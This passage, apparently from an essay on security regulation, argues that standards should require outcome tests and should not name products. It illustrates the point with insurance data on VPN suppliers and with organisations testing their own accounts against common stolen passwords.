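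Finally, a standard can require a test instead of a product. The research gives little support for naming products. Woods and Seymour cite insurance data in which organisations with exposed devices from one supplier of virtual private networks (VPNs, which give staff remote access) were three times as likely to make a claim. The supplier may not be at fault, but a standard that had named its product would have been hard to justify. A requirement to use a VPN would have been no better, because it would have treated every supplier the same.

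A test could have exposed the weakness of the old password rules within a day. Suppose a standard had told companies to try the 10,000 most common stolen passwords against their own accounts and count any successful login as a failure. "Password1!" meets the old requirements for capitals, numbers and symbols, but it would have failed the test once it was on the list. The company could then have chosen its own remedy, such as longer passwords, a list of banned ones or a second login factor. Someone would have to keep the list of stolen passwords current.
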